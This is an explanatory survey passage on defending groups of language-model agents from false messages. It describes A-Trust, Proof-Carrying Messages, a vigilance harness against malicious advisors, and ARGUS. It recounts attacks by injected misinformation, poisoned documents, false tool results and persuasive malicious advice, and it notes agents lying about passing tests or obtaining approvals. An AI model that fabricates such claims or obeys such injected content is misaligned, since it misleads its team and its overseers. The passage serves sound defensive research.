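| Method | Final result free of the falsehood | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own output | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
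| A guard accepts or blocks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Claim checks, fastest setting | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim checks, strictest setting | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

The guard that blocked whole messages kept most falsehoods out, but it usually left the group with no usable product. Claim checks could remove the false part of a message and pass on the rest. When Xie and colleagues left out the splitting step in a separate test, only 40% of runs ended free of the falsehood. Without screening and verification, 14% did. When the system checked claims but did not block them or roll anything back, the falsehood stayed in the agents' contexts and only 3% of runs ended free of it, about the same as with no defence.

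These results may overstate how well the verifier works, because Xie and colleagues built its knowledge base themselves and the attacks did not adapt to the defence. A coding agent working with software released last week may have no comparable knowledge base. Even so, the comparison with the whole-message guard is good evidence for splitting messages, since it shows what an agent loses when it must accept or reject a message as a whole.

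### A-Trust: judging a message from attention

Thorough checks take a lot of computation, so a lighter first pass over every message is attractive. He et al., whose attention measurements suggested that models react to faulty messages without reporting them, built such a pass, A-Trust. It scores each message on the six properties they drew from Grice.

The training examples came from the Trust Violation dataset, the messages mentioned earlier. He and colleagues took its factual errors and biased statements from existing datasets and used GPT-4o to write messages with the other four faults. The dataset also included messages with no fault. Each message's context contained an ordinary agent profile and a task in mathematics, programming or general knowledge.

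A-Trust then works in these steps:

1. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the context and the message. For each attention head in each layer, the software takes the weights *α* that run from the last token to the *n* tokens of the message and computes their geometric mean, (*α*₁ × *α*₂ × … × *α*ₙ)^(1/*n*).
2. It averages these values over the layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads per layer, so the message becomes a list of 32 numbers, *x*.
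3. Six logistic regressions, one for each property, turn the list into six probabilities. Each has the form 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*)), with its own learned weights *w* and constant *b*. By default, He and colleagues trained each one on 1,500 messages with the relevant fault and as many without it.
4. If any probability exceeds the cut-off for its property, the system filters the message out.

To choose a cut-off, He and colleagues maximised the share of faulty messages caught plus the share of sound ones accepted, minus the share of sound ones flagged and the share of faulty ones missed. The last two terms add nothing. If *D* is the share of faulty messages caught and *A* the share of sound ones accepted, the other two shares are 1 − *A* and 1 − *D*, and the sum comes to

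*D* + *A* − (1 − *A*) − (1 − *D*) = 2(*D* + *A*) − 2

So the rule maximises the sum of the detection rate and the correct-acceptance rate. It weights them equally, no matter how rare faulty messages are or how much each kind of mistake would harm the group.

On the Trust Violation dataset, the chosen cut-offs gave these results:

| Property | Messages with this fault caught | Messages without it flagged |
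|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 99% | 2% |
| Clarity | 98% | 9% |
| Quality of language | 95% | 6% |
| Logical consistency | 95% | 9% |
| Freedom from bias | 93% | 10% |
| Factual accuracy | 91% | 33% |

Factual accuracy is clearly the weakest result. The others are so good partly because the faults are blatant. For example, one "irrelevant" message answers a sum about selling apples by saying that honey never spoils. A well-written, on-topic message about a date type would have no fault except being false.

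He and colleagues therefore used two cut-offs for factual accuracy. The system accepts a message that scores below the lower one and rejects a message that scores above the upper one. It sends anything in between to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model connected to Google Search. The full system therefore doesn't judge truth from attention alone, and its results depend partly on what the search could find.

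They tested that system on groups of agents working on physics questions, general reasoning, mathematics and programming. In the main tests, an attacker rewrote messages between agents, altered an agent's profile or injected misinformation. A-Trust detected between 77% and 90% of the bad messages, depending on the task, the attack and the group's structure. Two other methods, perplexity (a measure of how improbable a model finds a text) and ratings from GPT-4o, detected between 43% and 68%. A-Trust also flagged about 7% to 10% of clean messages, counting only questions the group answered correctly. It took 0.41 seconds per message, compared with nearly 12 seconds for the GPT-4o ratings.

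The filter greatly reduced the damage from attacks. In groups arranged in a chain and working on physics, one attack made the group refuse 92.5% of questions, and A-Trust cut that to 14.1%. Injected misinformation raised the error rate to 67.7%, and A-Trust lowered it to 46.4%, not far above the same group's 41.7% with no attack or filter. The filter also reduced accuracy when there was no attack. He and colleagues say the loss was under 2%, but in their own results it ranges from 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points.

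A-Trust also worked when GPT-4o ran the agents and the small Llama model only read their messages, with detection rates between 79% and 89%. This matters because developers can't inspect attention inside most commercial models.

### When bad messages are rare

A detection rate of 80% does not mean that 80% of flagged messages are bad. Suppose a group exchanges 1,000 messages, of which 5% are bad, and the filter detects 80% of those while flagging 7% of the good ones:

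| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bad messages** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **Good messages** | 66.5 | 883.5 | 950 |

Only about 38% of the flagged messages (40 of 106.5) are bad, so a filter that discards everything it flags would throw away more good messages than bad ones. In He and colleagues' main experiments, one agent in four was usually compromised. If a quarter of the messages are bad, about 79% of those the same filter flags are bad. The filter therefore looks far more dependable in the experiments than it would in a group where bad messages are rarer.

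On physics questions in tree-shaped groups, perplexity caught about 53% of bad messages and flagged 3% of clean ones, while A-Trust caught about 85% and flagged 8%. If 5% of messages were bad, about 47% of perplexity's flags would be correct, compared with 35% of A-Trust's. Because perplexity misses nearly half the bad messages, A-Trust is the better choice if flagged messages are checked further, but it may be the worse choice if they are deleted.

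He and colleagues also kept a record for each sender, with the time, scores and flags of every message. If more than 80% of an agent's messages over the last 20 queries were flagged, the system removed it from the group. In their tests, this rule removed every malicious agent and no honest ones, but the malicious agents misled the others persistently. With the rates above, an agent that lied in half of its messages would have about 44% of all its messages flagged, so it would stay in the group. He and colleagues argue that the records would expose an agent that behaved well at first and then turned malicious, but they did not test such an attack. The records also do not help detect an error by a research agent that is usually right but has misread one page.

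### Records of where a claim came from

None of these checks can show whether the tester ran the trial upgrade it reports. The coder could repeat the trial, but that would waste the tester's work. The signatures described earlier would show only that the tester sent the message. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes Proof-Carrying Messages, in which a claim about an action comes with evidence from a source other than the agent making the claim.

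The evidence comes from a *signer*, a separate service that records the agents' actions in a log. Agents cannot write to the log or read the signer's keys, and the signer makes any later change to the log detectable. For actions that matter, another trusted service runs the tool and reports the result to the signer. An agent making a claim about its work attaches the relevant records and a short proof that they belong to the log, and the signer signs the whole message. The receiver's software checks all this in about a millisecond, without contacting the sender or the signer.

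Each claim gets one of three results. It is *proven* if the records come from a party other than the agent and show exactly what the claim states. It is *unproven* if there is no evidence, or only the agent's own report. It is *failed* if the evidence contradicts it or is invalid. The current version handles four kinds of claim:

| Claim | What a proof establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
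| These tests passed | This exact test command ran and reported success | Whether the tests covered the part that matters |
| This person approved it | A named person approved a recorded request | Whether the request was wise |
| The agent reached this site | A connection to the site took place | What the page contained, and whether the agent understood it |
| The agent wrote this file | The agent wrote this content to this location | Whether the content is true, or still there |

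Even these narrow claims need careful rules. The command `pytest || true` runs tests and then reports success even if they fail, so the protocol rejects it as a test command. An early draft of the protocol let an agent name a harmless file-reading step "refund-81-approved", get a person to approve that step, and then claim approval under that name. The protocol now requires records that show what the person was approving, and the receiver can require the approval to match the current request.

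Ghosh tested a checker on 926 messages generated from real test runs, web requests, file changes and approvals. Of these messages, 712 were lies of 16 kinds. The checker rejected 626 of the lies, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10. All ten relied on stale evidence. For example, a sender cited a passing test run after the code had changed and the same tests had failed. The checker marked as proven 76 of the 78 honest claims that had suitable evidence, and marked as unproven all 72 claims that rested only on an agent's own report. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which carries messages but does not check such claims, would have accepted all 712 lies. Ghosh's models of six deployed protocols accepted between 504 and 712 of them.

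Those figures come from the protocol's designer, Ghosh, who also chose the kinds of lie and built the rival protocols from their specifications instead of running them. On the first version of the benchmark, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies. Ghosh fixed the faults this revealed and ran an enlarged version of the same benchmark, so 10 in 712 is partly a score on problems already seen. PCM also missed the two targets Ghosh had set in advance, which were to accept no lies and to prove at least 99% of honest claims. Its checks also rely on the signer being secure, since anyone who controls the signer can forge records.

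For the upgrade, the researcher could prove that it had contacted the vendor's site, but not that the new version drops the date type. A record of the visit doesn't show whether the agent understood what it read, so an honest researcher that misread the page would still have valid proof of its visit.

The tester is in a better position because it could prove that a named set of trial bookings passed on the new version. That result is directly relevant to the coder's decision if the trials use the date columns. The coder should also check whether the recorded run came after the last change to the database, because an earlier pass may no longer hold. Ghosh recommends running the checker before the model sees the message and labelling each claim as either proven or only the sender's word. The model can then tell a recorded test result from the researcher's reading of a web page, even though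 both arrive in the same context.

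## Judging advice by what following it would do to the task

The researcher can prove that it visited the vendor's site, but the coder still has to decide whether to convert the date columns. The coder could set aside the researcher's reasons and ask only whether rewriting every date column as text, as the message recommends, would break the booking site. Checking a message against a goal in this way is called goal-conditioned verification. Here the goal is the group's own objective, but a receiver can also ask what outcome a message seems designed to bring about.

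The receiving agent extracts the recommended action from the message, then estimates how that action would affect the shared objective. It makes the estimate through a separate query to the model, with the task and the proposed action in the context but none of the sender's arguments. *Under the Influence*, the study of agents that take advice, tested this method on six models.

### Good and bad advisors

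The first version of the study, from February 2026, used only Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The October version has three main tasks that are closer to what agents do at work. In web navigation, the player follows links between pages to find a safe free demo of a video game without installing a virus or running out of moves. The pages come from real scam and virus sites, which the models saw only as text. In online commerce, the player picks the best of four listings for an item such as a car or computer, and some listings are priced too low to be genuine. In code merging, the player picks one of four proposed changes to a program, and a wrong choice can make the program unsafe.

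A second model, GPT-5, advised the player in one or two sentences. Its instructions specified which choice to argue for or against, so it didn't have to solve the task itself. Among listings for a 1969 Camaro, the helpful advisor recommended a car with recent professional work and warned that a $40,000 convertible was suspiciously cheap. The malicious advisor recommended that convertible on the grounds that it was half the price of the others. The player was told only that the recommendation came from another player.

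| Task | Instances | Success without advice | With malicious advice | With helpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Web navigation** | 4 | 79.2% | 29.2% | 83.3% |
| **Code merging** | 10 | 66.7% | 40.8% | 98.3% |
| **Online commerce** | 10 | 67.8% | 21.7% | 91.7% |
| **Average of the tasks** | | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% |

Malicious advice lowered success by 40.6 points on average, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. No model resisted malicious advice in every task. With malicious advice, Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell by only 10 points in code merging, but from 75% to zero in web navigation. It also rejected good advice, choosing the right listing 60% of the time with a helpful advisor and 70% with no advice.

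### Rating an action as harmful and taking it anyway

In the study, the models also rated the actions the advisors recommended, on a scale from −1 (harmful) to 1 (safely advances the task). The malicious advisors' choices averaged −0.47 and the helpful advisors' choices averaged 0.54. All six models rated the good actions significantly higher than the bad ones. The gap was smallest in web navigation, where the right links averaged only 0.05, probably because almost every page in that task looks dangerous.

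The models could usually tell good recommendations from bad ones, but they often followed the bad ones anyway. *Under the Influence* attributes this to naive trust in the advisor. It suggests that companies may have caused the problem by training models on human approval, which can reward agreeing with people even when they are wrong.

But models also fail to act on information they have when nobody is advising them. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied three open models that had to cross a small grid with obstacles or buy products in a simulated shop. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula that reads information from a model's internal activity, to predict which of the available actions was best. In the grid, the probe identified the best action while the model chose a worse one at 34% to 58% of decision points, depending on the model. The opposite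 happened at less than 2%. In the shop, this happened in 40% to 44% of decisions, and the opposite happened in 8% to 13%.

A model's stated judgements are easier to interpret than the results of a probe, which can find information that the model never uses to compare actions. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) had a model calculate a score for each option in a game of repeated choices. The model's written reasoning identified the highest-scoring option in 89% of cases, and the paper calls its failure to act on that knowledge a *knowing-doing gap*. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) also reports a gap between models' stated beliefs and their actions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three cases in which a model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved that way.

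Naive trust may therefore be only part of the explanation. A malicious advisor could be exploiting a weak link between the model's judgements and its actions that exists even without the advisor. Either way, asking the model for an estimate won't help much if it can still ignore that estimate.

### Hiding the arguments

The coder could estimate the value of converting the columns while the researcher's message is still in its context, but the arguments in that message can change the estimate. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive language to solutions of mathematics problems and asked 14 models to grade them. All 14 were susceptible, and they often scored wrong solutions too highly.

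A message can mislead an agent even when its sender isn't trying to persuade. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested models that judge answers to questions about images. Ordinary plausible explanations shifted their judgements about as much, on average, as deliberate persuasion did. An honest researcher that has misread the release notes could distort the coder's estimate with a plausible explanation.

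Telling a model to disregard something it has read is not a reliable alternative. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave two models yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared each answer with the one the same model gave when the text left out the person's race and gender. Then they asked the models to answer as if they didn't know those facts. This moved the answers further from those given without the facts, raising the average difference in the models' raw scores from 1.3 to 5.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 3.9 to 9.2 for GPT-4.1.

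The successful method was to send the edited question to a fresh copy of the model and show the copy's answer to the original, but the original still sometimes overruled the copy. In disputes between the user and someone else, GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% of the time when it didn't. Both models are older, and a teammate's argument is a different kind of influence from a person's race or gender. But the results support both using a separate context for the estimate and taking the final decision away from the model that read the arguments.

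### The vigilance harness

*Under the Influence* does both in what it calls a vigilance harness. For each decision, the software makes three queries to the same model, each in its own context:

1. The first query contains the advice and the available actions. The model returns the single action that the advice recommends.
2. The second contains the situation and that action, but not the advice. The model returns a value *v* between −1 and 1.
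3. The third contains the task alone. The model returns the action it would choose without advice.

The software then combines the answers using two numbers between 0 and 1. The advisor's utility, *λ*, starts at 0.5 and changes with each recommendation. The agent's capability, *τ*, is a fixed value, which in the main tests was an estimate of how often that model succeeded at that task without advice.

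To update *λ*, the software first converts the value into two likelihoods, one for a helpful advisor and one for a malicious advisor:

ℓ(helpful) = (1 + *v*) ÷ 2

ℓ(malicious) = 1 − ℓ(helpful) = (1 − *v*) ÷ 2

Bayes' rule, which the coder used earlier on the researcher's report, then gives the probability that the advisor is helpful:

P = ℓ(helpful) × *λ* ÷ [ℓ(helpful) × *λ* + ℓ(malicious) × (1 − *λ*)]

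The software moves *λ* only part of the way towards this result:

*λ*(new) = *λ* + *α* × |*v*| × (P − *λ*)

Here *α* is the step size, which was 0.5 in the tests, and |*v*| is the absolute value of *v*. When *v* is near zero, *λ* hardly changes. The software then gives each action *τ* points if the model chose it without advice and *λ* points if the advisor recommended it, and takes the action with the most points.

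Suppose an advisor recommends an action and the second query returns a value of −0.6. The likelihoods are 0.2 for a helpful advisor and 0.8 for a malicious one. Since *λ* starts at 0.5, P is 0.2. The step is 0.5 × 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.09, so the advisor's utility falls to 0.41. If the model had a capability of 0.7 and preferred a different action, that action would be chosen, because 0.7 is greater than 0.41.

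In these formulas, "malicious" also covers an honest advisor that recommends a harmful action. That advisor gets the same low value as a liar, and *λ* falls by the same amount. This is reasonable if the agent only has to decide whether to follow the advice, since following either advisor would harm the task.

### When advice can win

The formulas have two consequences that *Under the Influence* doesn't state. If the advisor recommends what the agent would have done anyway, that action gets both sets of points and wins. If they disagree, one action gets *λ* and the other gets *τ*, so the advice wins only when the advisor's utility exceeds the agent's capability.

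For a single message, with *λ* starting at 0.5 and a step size of 0.5, the update simplifies to

*λ*(new) = 0.5 + 0.25 × *v* × |*v*|

Even a perfect value of 1 raises *λ* only to 0.75. An agent that succeeds more than 75% of the time on its own will therefore never follow one-off advice that differs from its own choice, however good the recommended action looks. For less capable agents, the value has to clear a threshold:

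| Agent's capability (*τ*) | Value needed for one-off advice to win |
|---|---|
| **0.2** | Any value, even −1 |
| **0.5** | Above 0 |
| **0.6** | Above 0.63 |
| **0.7** | Above 0.89 |
| **0.75 or more** | No value is high enough |

This deduction assumes that the software updates *λ* before it chooses an action, and that *λ* returns to 0.5 for each new instance. The paper describes the update first but gives no code. Its appendix has further results with *τ* fixed at 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Readers can use these to check both assumptions in code merging and online commerce, where each instance is a single decision.

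With *τ* at 0.5, agents in code merging succeeded 100% of the time with helpful advice and 55% with malicious advice. If the choice came before the update, *λ* would always equal *τ*, and the value estimate couldn't affect the outcome. Agents that always broke this tie in favour of the advice would succeed about 100% of the time with helpful advice and about 0% with malicious advice. Agents that always broke it the other way would succeed about 67% of the time in both cases. Neither pattern matches the actual results, so the update seems to come before the choice.

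With *τ* at 0.8, agents given helpful advice succeeded 68.3% of the time in code merging, almost the same as without advice. If *λ* had carried over between instances, two good recommendations would have raised it above 0.8, and the agents would have started following the advice. So the harness seems to have reset *λ* for each instance in these two tasks, although the paper describes it as an evolving estimate.

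The thresholds also help to explain why helpful advice raised success more in code merging than in online commerce. In code merging, the helpful advisors' choices had an average value of 0.92, which gives a *λ* of 0.71. That is above the unaided success rate of four of the six models, and the harness raised average success from 66.7% without advice to 83.3%. In online commerce, the average value was 0.65, so *λ* would be about 0.60. Almost all the models succeeded at least that often without advice, and average success rose only from 67.8% to 71.7%. These comparisons are rough because individual values vary around the averages.

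If *λ* does build up over several messages, an agent can take an action that it has just estimated to be harmful. After five recommendations with a value of 0.6, *λ* reaches 0.83. A sixth with a value of −0.6 lowers it only to 0.75, so an agent with a capability of 0.7 would still follow the advice. This happens because the final choice depends on the advisor's utility, and the value of the current action affects the choice only through that utility.

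A single capability figure for a whole task is also crude, because an agent may be good at some decisions within the task and poor at others. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system in which agents that learn by trial and error can ask a language model for advice. The system sets separate confidence bounds for each action and uses them to choose an action. It also estimates beforehand whether asking is worth the cost, since even in an unfamiliar situation an agent needs no advice if the same action is best under every plausible estimate.

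### What the harness recovers and what it costs

*Under the Influence* compared the harness with a much simpler measure, a warning in the player's instructions. The warning said that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative, and that the player should follow it only if it believed the recommendation was correct. These are the average success rates over the three tasks:

| | Malicious advice | Helpful advice |
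|---|---|---|
| **Advice without any safeguard** | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| **Advice with the warning** | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| **Advice through the harness** | 66.9% | 73.9% |
| **No advice** | 71.2% | 71.2% |

Under malicious advice, the harness recovered 36.4 points, twice the warning's 18.1. Under helpful advice, the harness reduced performance by 17.2 points and the warning reduced it by 15.6. In code merging, the harness recovered 22.5 points from malicious advice, while the warning recovered less than one. The malicious advisors' technical objections may have been too plausible for general suspicion to help. For example, one advisor attacked a sound check on web addresses by describing unusual inputs that might get past it.

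An agent with the harness performs almost as if it had received no advice. By these averages, an agent should accept advice without any safeguard if fewer than about 32% of its advisors are malicious, and ignore all advice if more than about 39% are. Between those thresholds the harness is best, but it beats the better of those two choices by less than half a point. The warning is never the best option. An agent that doesn't know how many of its advisors are malicious might still use the harness to avoid the heavy losses from trusting a bad one, though ignoring all advice would protect it slightly better.

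That poor showing has more to do with the capability setting than with the value estimates. At *τ* = 0.5, the harness follows one-off advice whenever the estimated value is positive. These are the averages for code merging and online commerce:

| | Malicious advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice without any safeguard** | 31% | 95% |
| **Harness, *τ* set to each model's unaided success rate** | 65% | 78% |
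| **Harness, *τ* = 0.5** | 57% | 97% |
| **No advice** | 67% | 67% |

The lower setting keeps all the benefit of helpful advice and prevents most of the harm from malicious advice. In these two tasks it would beat the main setting as long as fewer than about 70% of the advisors were malicious. The paper recommends setting *τ* as close as possible to the agent's true capability. That gives the better balance across all three tasks combined, but only because of the web navigation results.

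Web navigation is also the task the formulas explain least well. With *τ* at 0.2, an agent should have followed most of the helpful advisor's links, at least early on, yet only 20.8% of runs succeeded, compared with 83.3% for players that simply read the helpful advice. Something other than the balance between *λ* and *τ* must have gone wrong, perhaps in the query that extracts the recommended link.

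The lower setting also gives a rough measure of the knowing-doing gap. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) argues that researchers should measure how much an agent loses by not acting on what it knows against a reference player that has no extra information. A player that follows advice only when its own estimate is positive comes close to that reference. In the two tasks, ordinary players lost about 36 points to malicious advice and would have avoided about 25 points of that loss by acting on their own estimates. Some of that improvement comes from the third query, in which the model chooses its own action without having read the arguments.

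### What the estimator cannot see

In code merging, the estimator can read the proposed code, and in online commerce it can read the listings, so it has much of the evidence it needs without the advisor's arguments. But for the coder on the database upgrade, the evidence that matters is what the release notes say about date columns, and that is in the message the estimator is not allowed to see.

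Without the researcher's claim, the estimator has only the prior of 0.2, at which converting the columns has an expected score of 32 out of 100, or −0.36 on a scale from −1 to 1. The researcher's utility would fall to 0.47, and a coder of ordinary capability would leave the columns alone. If the researcher is very reliable and raises a false alarm only 2% of the time, its report should raise the probability to about 0.92, which gives converting the columns an expected score of 75 and leaving them alone a score of 8. But the harness would still give −0.36, because it removes the claim along with the argument. Groups divide work so that one agent can act on what another has read, and a fully blind estimator discards that information.

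It might be better to give the estimator the facts the coder has checked, but not the sender's argument for acting on them. If a trial upgrade had failed at the date columns, the estimator could read the error and the trial's result. Using the probability of 0.96 calculated earlier, it should then value converting the columns at about 77 points and leaving them alone at about 4. *Under the Influence* did not test this arrangement.

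Some messages recommend no action. To judge the claim "The new version reserves the word 'slot'," the coder would first have to work out what it would do if it believed the claim, perhaps rename the column, and then estimate the value of doing that. This can work when the claim points to an obvious action, but it works badly for false reassurance. If the researcher wrote that the new version handles dates exactly as before, the coder might skip a trial it would otherwise have run. The harm would come from skipping the trial, and the message would contain no action for the first query to extract.

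The harness also needs a short list of possible actions, such as the links on a page or four proposed changes. It counts two actions as the same only if they match exactly. A coder writing database commands could express the same conversion in many ways, so the harness would have to recognise when two commands do the same thing.

The experiments don't show how well the method would work with ordinary teammates. The advisors knew the right answer, so every helpful recommendation was correct and every malicious one was wrong. No advisor was honest but sometimes mistaken, like a researcher that is right 80% of the time. There were also only 24 instances in all, and in web navigation each model's success rate with advice is a multiple of 25%, so one different outcome can change it by 25 points. The main setting for *τ* came from the models' results on the same tasks, whereas a new agent would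 have to guess it. With *τ* set far too low, at 0.2, average success under malicious advice was 1.4%, compared with 30.6% for players that had no safeguard.

Estimates also become less reliable when the harm appears late. An appendix to the October version reports results for the same six models on ten Sokoban puzzles. Malicious advice lowered success by 20 points on average, and the models rated the bad moves less negatively than they rated bad actions in the other three tasks. A push that traps a box can look harmless until many moves later. In Sokoban, the simple warning protected players from malicious advice better than the harness did. Converting the date columns could go wrong in a similar way if all the trial bookings passed but the first monthly report that sorts by date failed three weeks later.

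## Working out what a false message is meant to achieve

A coder that can't foresee the effect of converting the date columns may still notice that several messages steer the group towards doing so. Suppose the researcher tells the coder to convert the columns and tells the tester to skip the monthly report. Each message might look reasonable alone, but together they would lead the group to convert its dates and never test the result.

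Another form of goal-conditioned verification infers the outcome that a misleading message promotes, then looks for other messages that promote the same outcome. It doesn't estimate how a recommended action would affect the shared objective. Li, Mi and colleagues (2026) built a system called ARGUS on this idea, described in *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems*. The "goal" in "goal-aware" is mainly the inferred goal of the misinformation, called the *aim* here to distinguish it from the group's own objective.

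A message can have an aim in this sense even if its sender means no harm. A researcher that has misread the release notes isn't trying to damage the booking site, but its report still pushes the coder towards converting the columns.

### The MisinfoTask dataset

Earlier tests of groups of agents under attack had mostly used simple questions. Li and colleagues wanted tasks in which a falsehood could do damage gradually, so they wrote MisinfoTask, a set of 108 tasks that a group has to plan and divide among its agents. The tasks involve carrying out procedures, reasoning about concepts, checking facts, interpreting formal languages and analysing logic. Each comes with a misleading aim, four to eight plausible but false arguments for it, the facts that refute them and a reference solution.

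The blogger chipkkang9 (2026), in a review of the paper, gives the example of a claim that wind power needs more land than any other renewable source. A filter for malicious content would probably pass the claim because it contains no unsafe request. But a group planning an energy strategy could adopt it as a premise and produce a poor plan.

In the experiments, falsehoods entered a group through one agent's altered instructions, misleading documents in a shared reference store, or false results from a tool. GPT-4o then scored each final output *O*ₖ against two different goals:

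Misinformation toxicity = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ Score(*O*ₖ, misleading aim of task *k*)

Task success = share of the *N* tasks for which Score(*O*ₖ, objective of task *k*) ≥ *θ*

Toxicity runs from 0 to 10, and a higher score means the output agrees more closely with the misleading aim. The group's own objective appears only in the measure of success, where *θ* is the pass mark. One model gave all the scores, so any bias in its scoring affects both measures.

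Li and colleagues ran the groups for five rounds on each of four models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Without an attack, average toxicity was 1.28 and the groups succeeded at 87.47% of the tasks. With an attack and no defence, toxicity rose to about 4.71 and success fell to 67.70%. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may resist attacks better.

### How ARGUS follows an aim

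ARGUS checks messages on selected channels. Before the agents have exchanged any messages, it has only the graph of channels to go on, so it scores each channel *e* by *edge betweenness*. This measure is high for channels that lie on many of the shortest routes between agents:

Position(*e*) = (1 ÷ *C*) × Σ [*σ*ᵢⱼ(*e*) ÷ *σ*ᵢⱼ], summed over all pairs of different agents *i* and *j*

Here *σ*ᵢⱼ is the number of shortest routes from agent *i* to agent *j*, *σ*ᵢⱼ(*e*) is the number of those that use channel *e*, and *C* is a scaling constant. In a one-way chain of four agents, the middle channel lies on four of the six routes and each outer channel lies on three. ARGUS also prioritizes each agent's best outgoing channel, so that it doesn't focus only on a few senders.

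A correction agent, which is another language model, then reads the messages on the chosen channels:

1. It splits a message into sentences and marks the suspicious ones. These may state doubtful facts, contradict each other, defy common sense or be vague.
2. It compares each suspicious sentence with what its own model knows.
3. If it finds an important conflict, it rewrites the message to explain the error, and keeps the useful parts. It tries to persuade the receiver instead of just labelling the sentence false.
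4. If the falsehood looks organised or deliberately leading, it writes down the aim that the message seems to serve.

Suppose the researcher writes to the tester: "The bookings table has 14 date columns. Text columns always sort dates in calendar order. You can skip the monthly report." The correction agent can't check the number of columns, but it should know the second sentence is false, because text sorts character by character, which puts "10 March" before "2 March". The rewritten message would explain this and advise the tester to run the report. The correction agent might record the aim as "get the group to store its dates as text".

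In later rounds, ARGUS uses the recorded aims to decide which channels to watch. It turns each aim and each sentence into an embedding. With *p* aims on record, the score of a sentence *s* is its average similarity to them:

*S*(*s*) = (1 ÷ *p*) × Σ cos(*s*, aimᵢ)

The cosine, cos, is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. ARGUS treats scores below a cut-off as zero, and gives each channel the highest score of any sentence that passed through it in the previous round. It then combines this with the channel's position and the number of messages it carried. The preprint version of the paper uses these weights:

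Score(*e*) = 0.2 × position + 0.2 × frequency + 0.6 × similarity to the aims

The figures below are an invented example from the database group, with frequency scaled to run from 0 to 1 and a similarity cut-off of 0.5:

| | Planner to coder | Researcher to coder |
|---|---|---|
| **Position** | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| **Frequency** | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| **Similarity of the closest sentence** | 0.3, which counts as 0 | 0.8 |
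| **Score** | 0.34 | 0.58 |

If ARGUS considered only position, it would watch the planner's channel first. Once it has inferred an aim from the message to the tester, it gives priority to the researcher's less busy channel to the coder, where it finds the report that the new version drops the date type.

Similarity to the aim isn't evidence that this report is false. If the vendor really had dropped the date type, honest agents would also urge the coder to convert the columns. Because embeddings mostly reflect subject matter, the warning "Do not convert the date columns to text" would probably get a high score too. These high scores do little harm in ARGUS, which uses them only to decide which channels to read, but a filter that deleted high-scoring messages could delete the warning as well as the false report.

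Averaging over the aims is a weakness, though. Suppose the correction agent has recorded a second, unrelated aim, and the researcher's sentence has a similarity of 0.8 to one and 0.1 to the other. The average is 0.45, which is below the cut-off, so the channel's score falls from 0.58 to 0.10. Using the highest similarity instead would avoid this.

### How much damage ARGUS prevented

ARGUS reduced toxicity for every type of attack, but by different amounts. *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* reports these averages:

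| How the falsehood entered the group | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| **Altered instructions** | 28.18% |
| **Misleading documents** | 20.38% |
| **False tool results** | 35.95% |

The mean of the three is 28.17%, the figure in the conference version. Li and colleagues' May 2025 preprint also gives an average of 38.24%, perhaps because it measures the reduction from a different starting point. Across the four models, ARGUS lowered average toxicity from 4.71 to about 3.40, a reduction of 28%. Toxicity was already 1.28 without an attack, so the attacks had added 3.43 points, and ARGUS removed about 38% of those. The 28.17% is therefore the right figure for the overall reduction in toxicity.

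Average success rose by 10.33 percentage points, from 67.7% to 78.0%. This recovered about half of what the attacks had cost.

Misleading documents may have been the hardest to deal with because any agent could retrieve them directly. ARGUS corrects messages between agents, and a document that an agent retrieves itself doesn't pass through the channels ARGUS monitors. The results also suggest that identifying the aim more accurately doesn't necessarily give better protection. According to chipkkang9, the correction agent identified aims most accurately when the falsehood came from altered instructions, but toxicity fell further when the falsehood came from a tool.

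Li and colleagues compared ARGUS with two other defences. Self-Check tells the agents to re-evaluate the information they receive. G-Safeguard uses a trained network to find suspicious agents and cuts their channels. These are averages over the three types of attack for two of the models:

| | GPT-4o-mini: toxicity | GPT-4o-mini: success | GPT-4o: toxicity | GPT-4o: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
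| **No defence** | 5.22 | 67.4% | 4.90 | 67.1% |
| **Self-Check** | 5.02 | 68.4% | 4.75 | 68.4% |
| **G-Safeguard** | 4.07 | 68.8% | 4.04 | 65.6% |
| **ARGUS** | 3.43 | 78.4% | 3.51 | 77.0% |

G-Safeguard removed much of the toxicity but hardly changed the success rate, which fell slightly with GPT-4o. Cutting a channel probably removed information the group needed, as the guard that blocked whole messages did in Xie and colleagues' tests.

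### Finding the message or knowing the truth

Li and colleagues also removed parts of ARGUS one at a time, and in a separate test gave the correction agent the true answer. These are the toxicity scores:

| | Altered instructions | Misleading documents | False tool results |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No defence** | 4.88 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| **Full ARGUS** | 3.50 | 3.93 | 2.77 |
| **Without re-ranking channels** | 4.55 | 4.56 | 3.80 |
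| **Without step-by-step reasoning** | 3.90 | 4.15 | 2.98 |
| **Without correction over several rounds** | 4.63 | 4.61 | 3.88 |
| **With the true answer supplied** | 3.32 | 3.77 | 2.54 |

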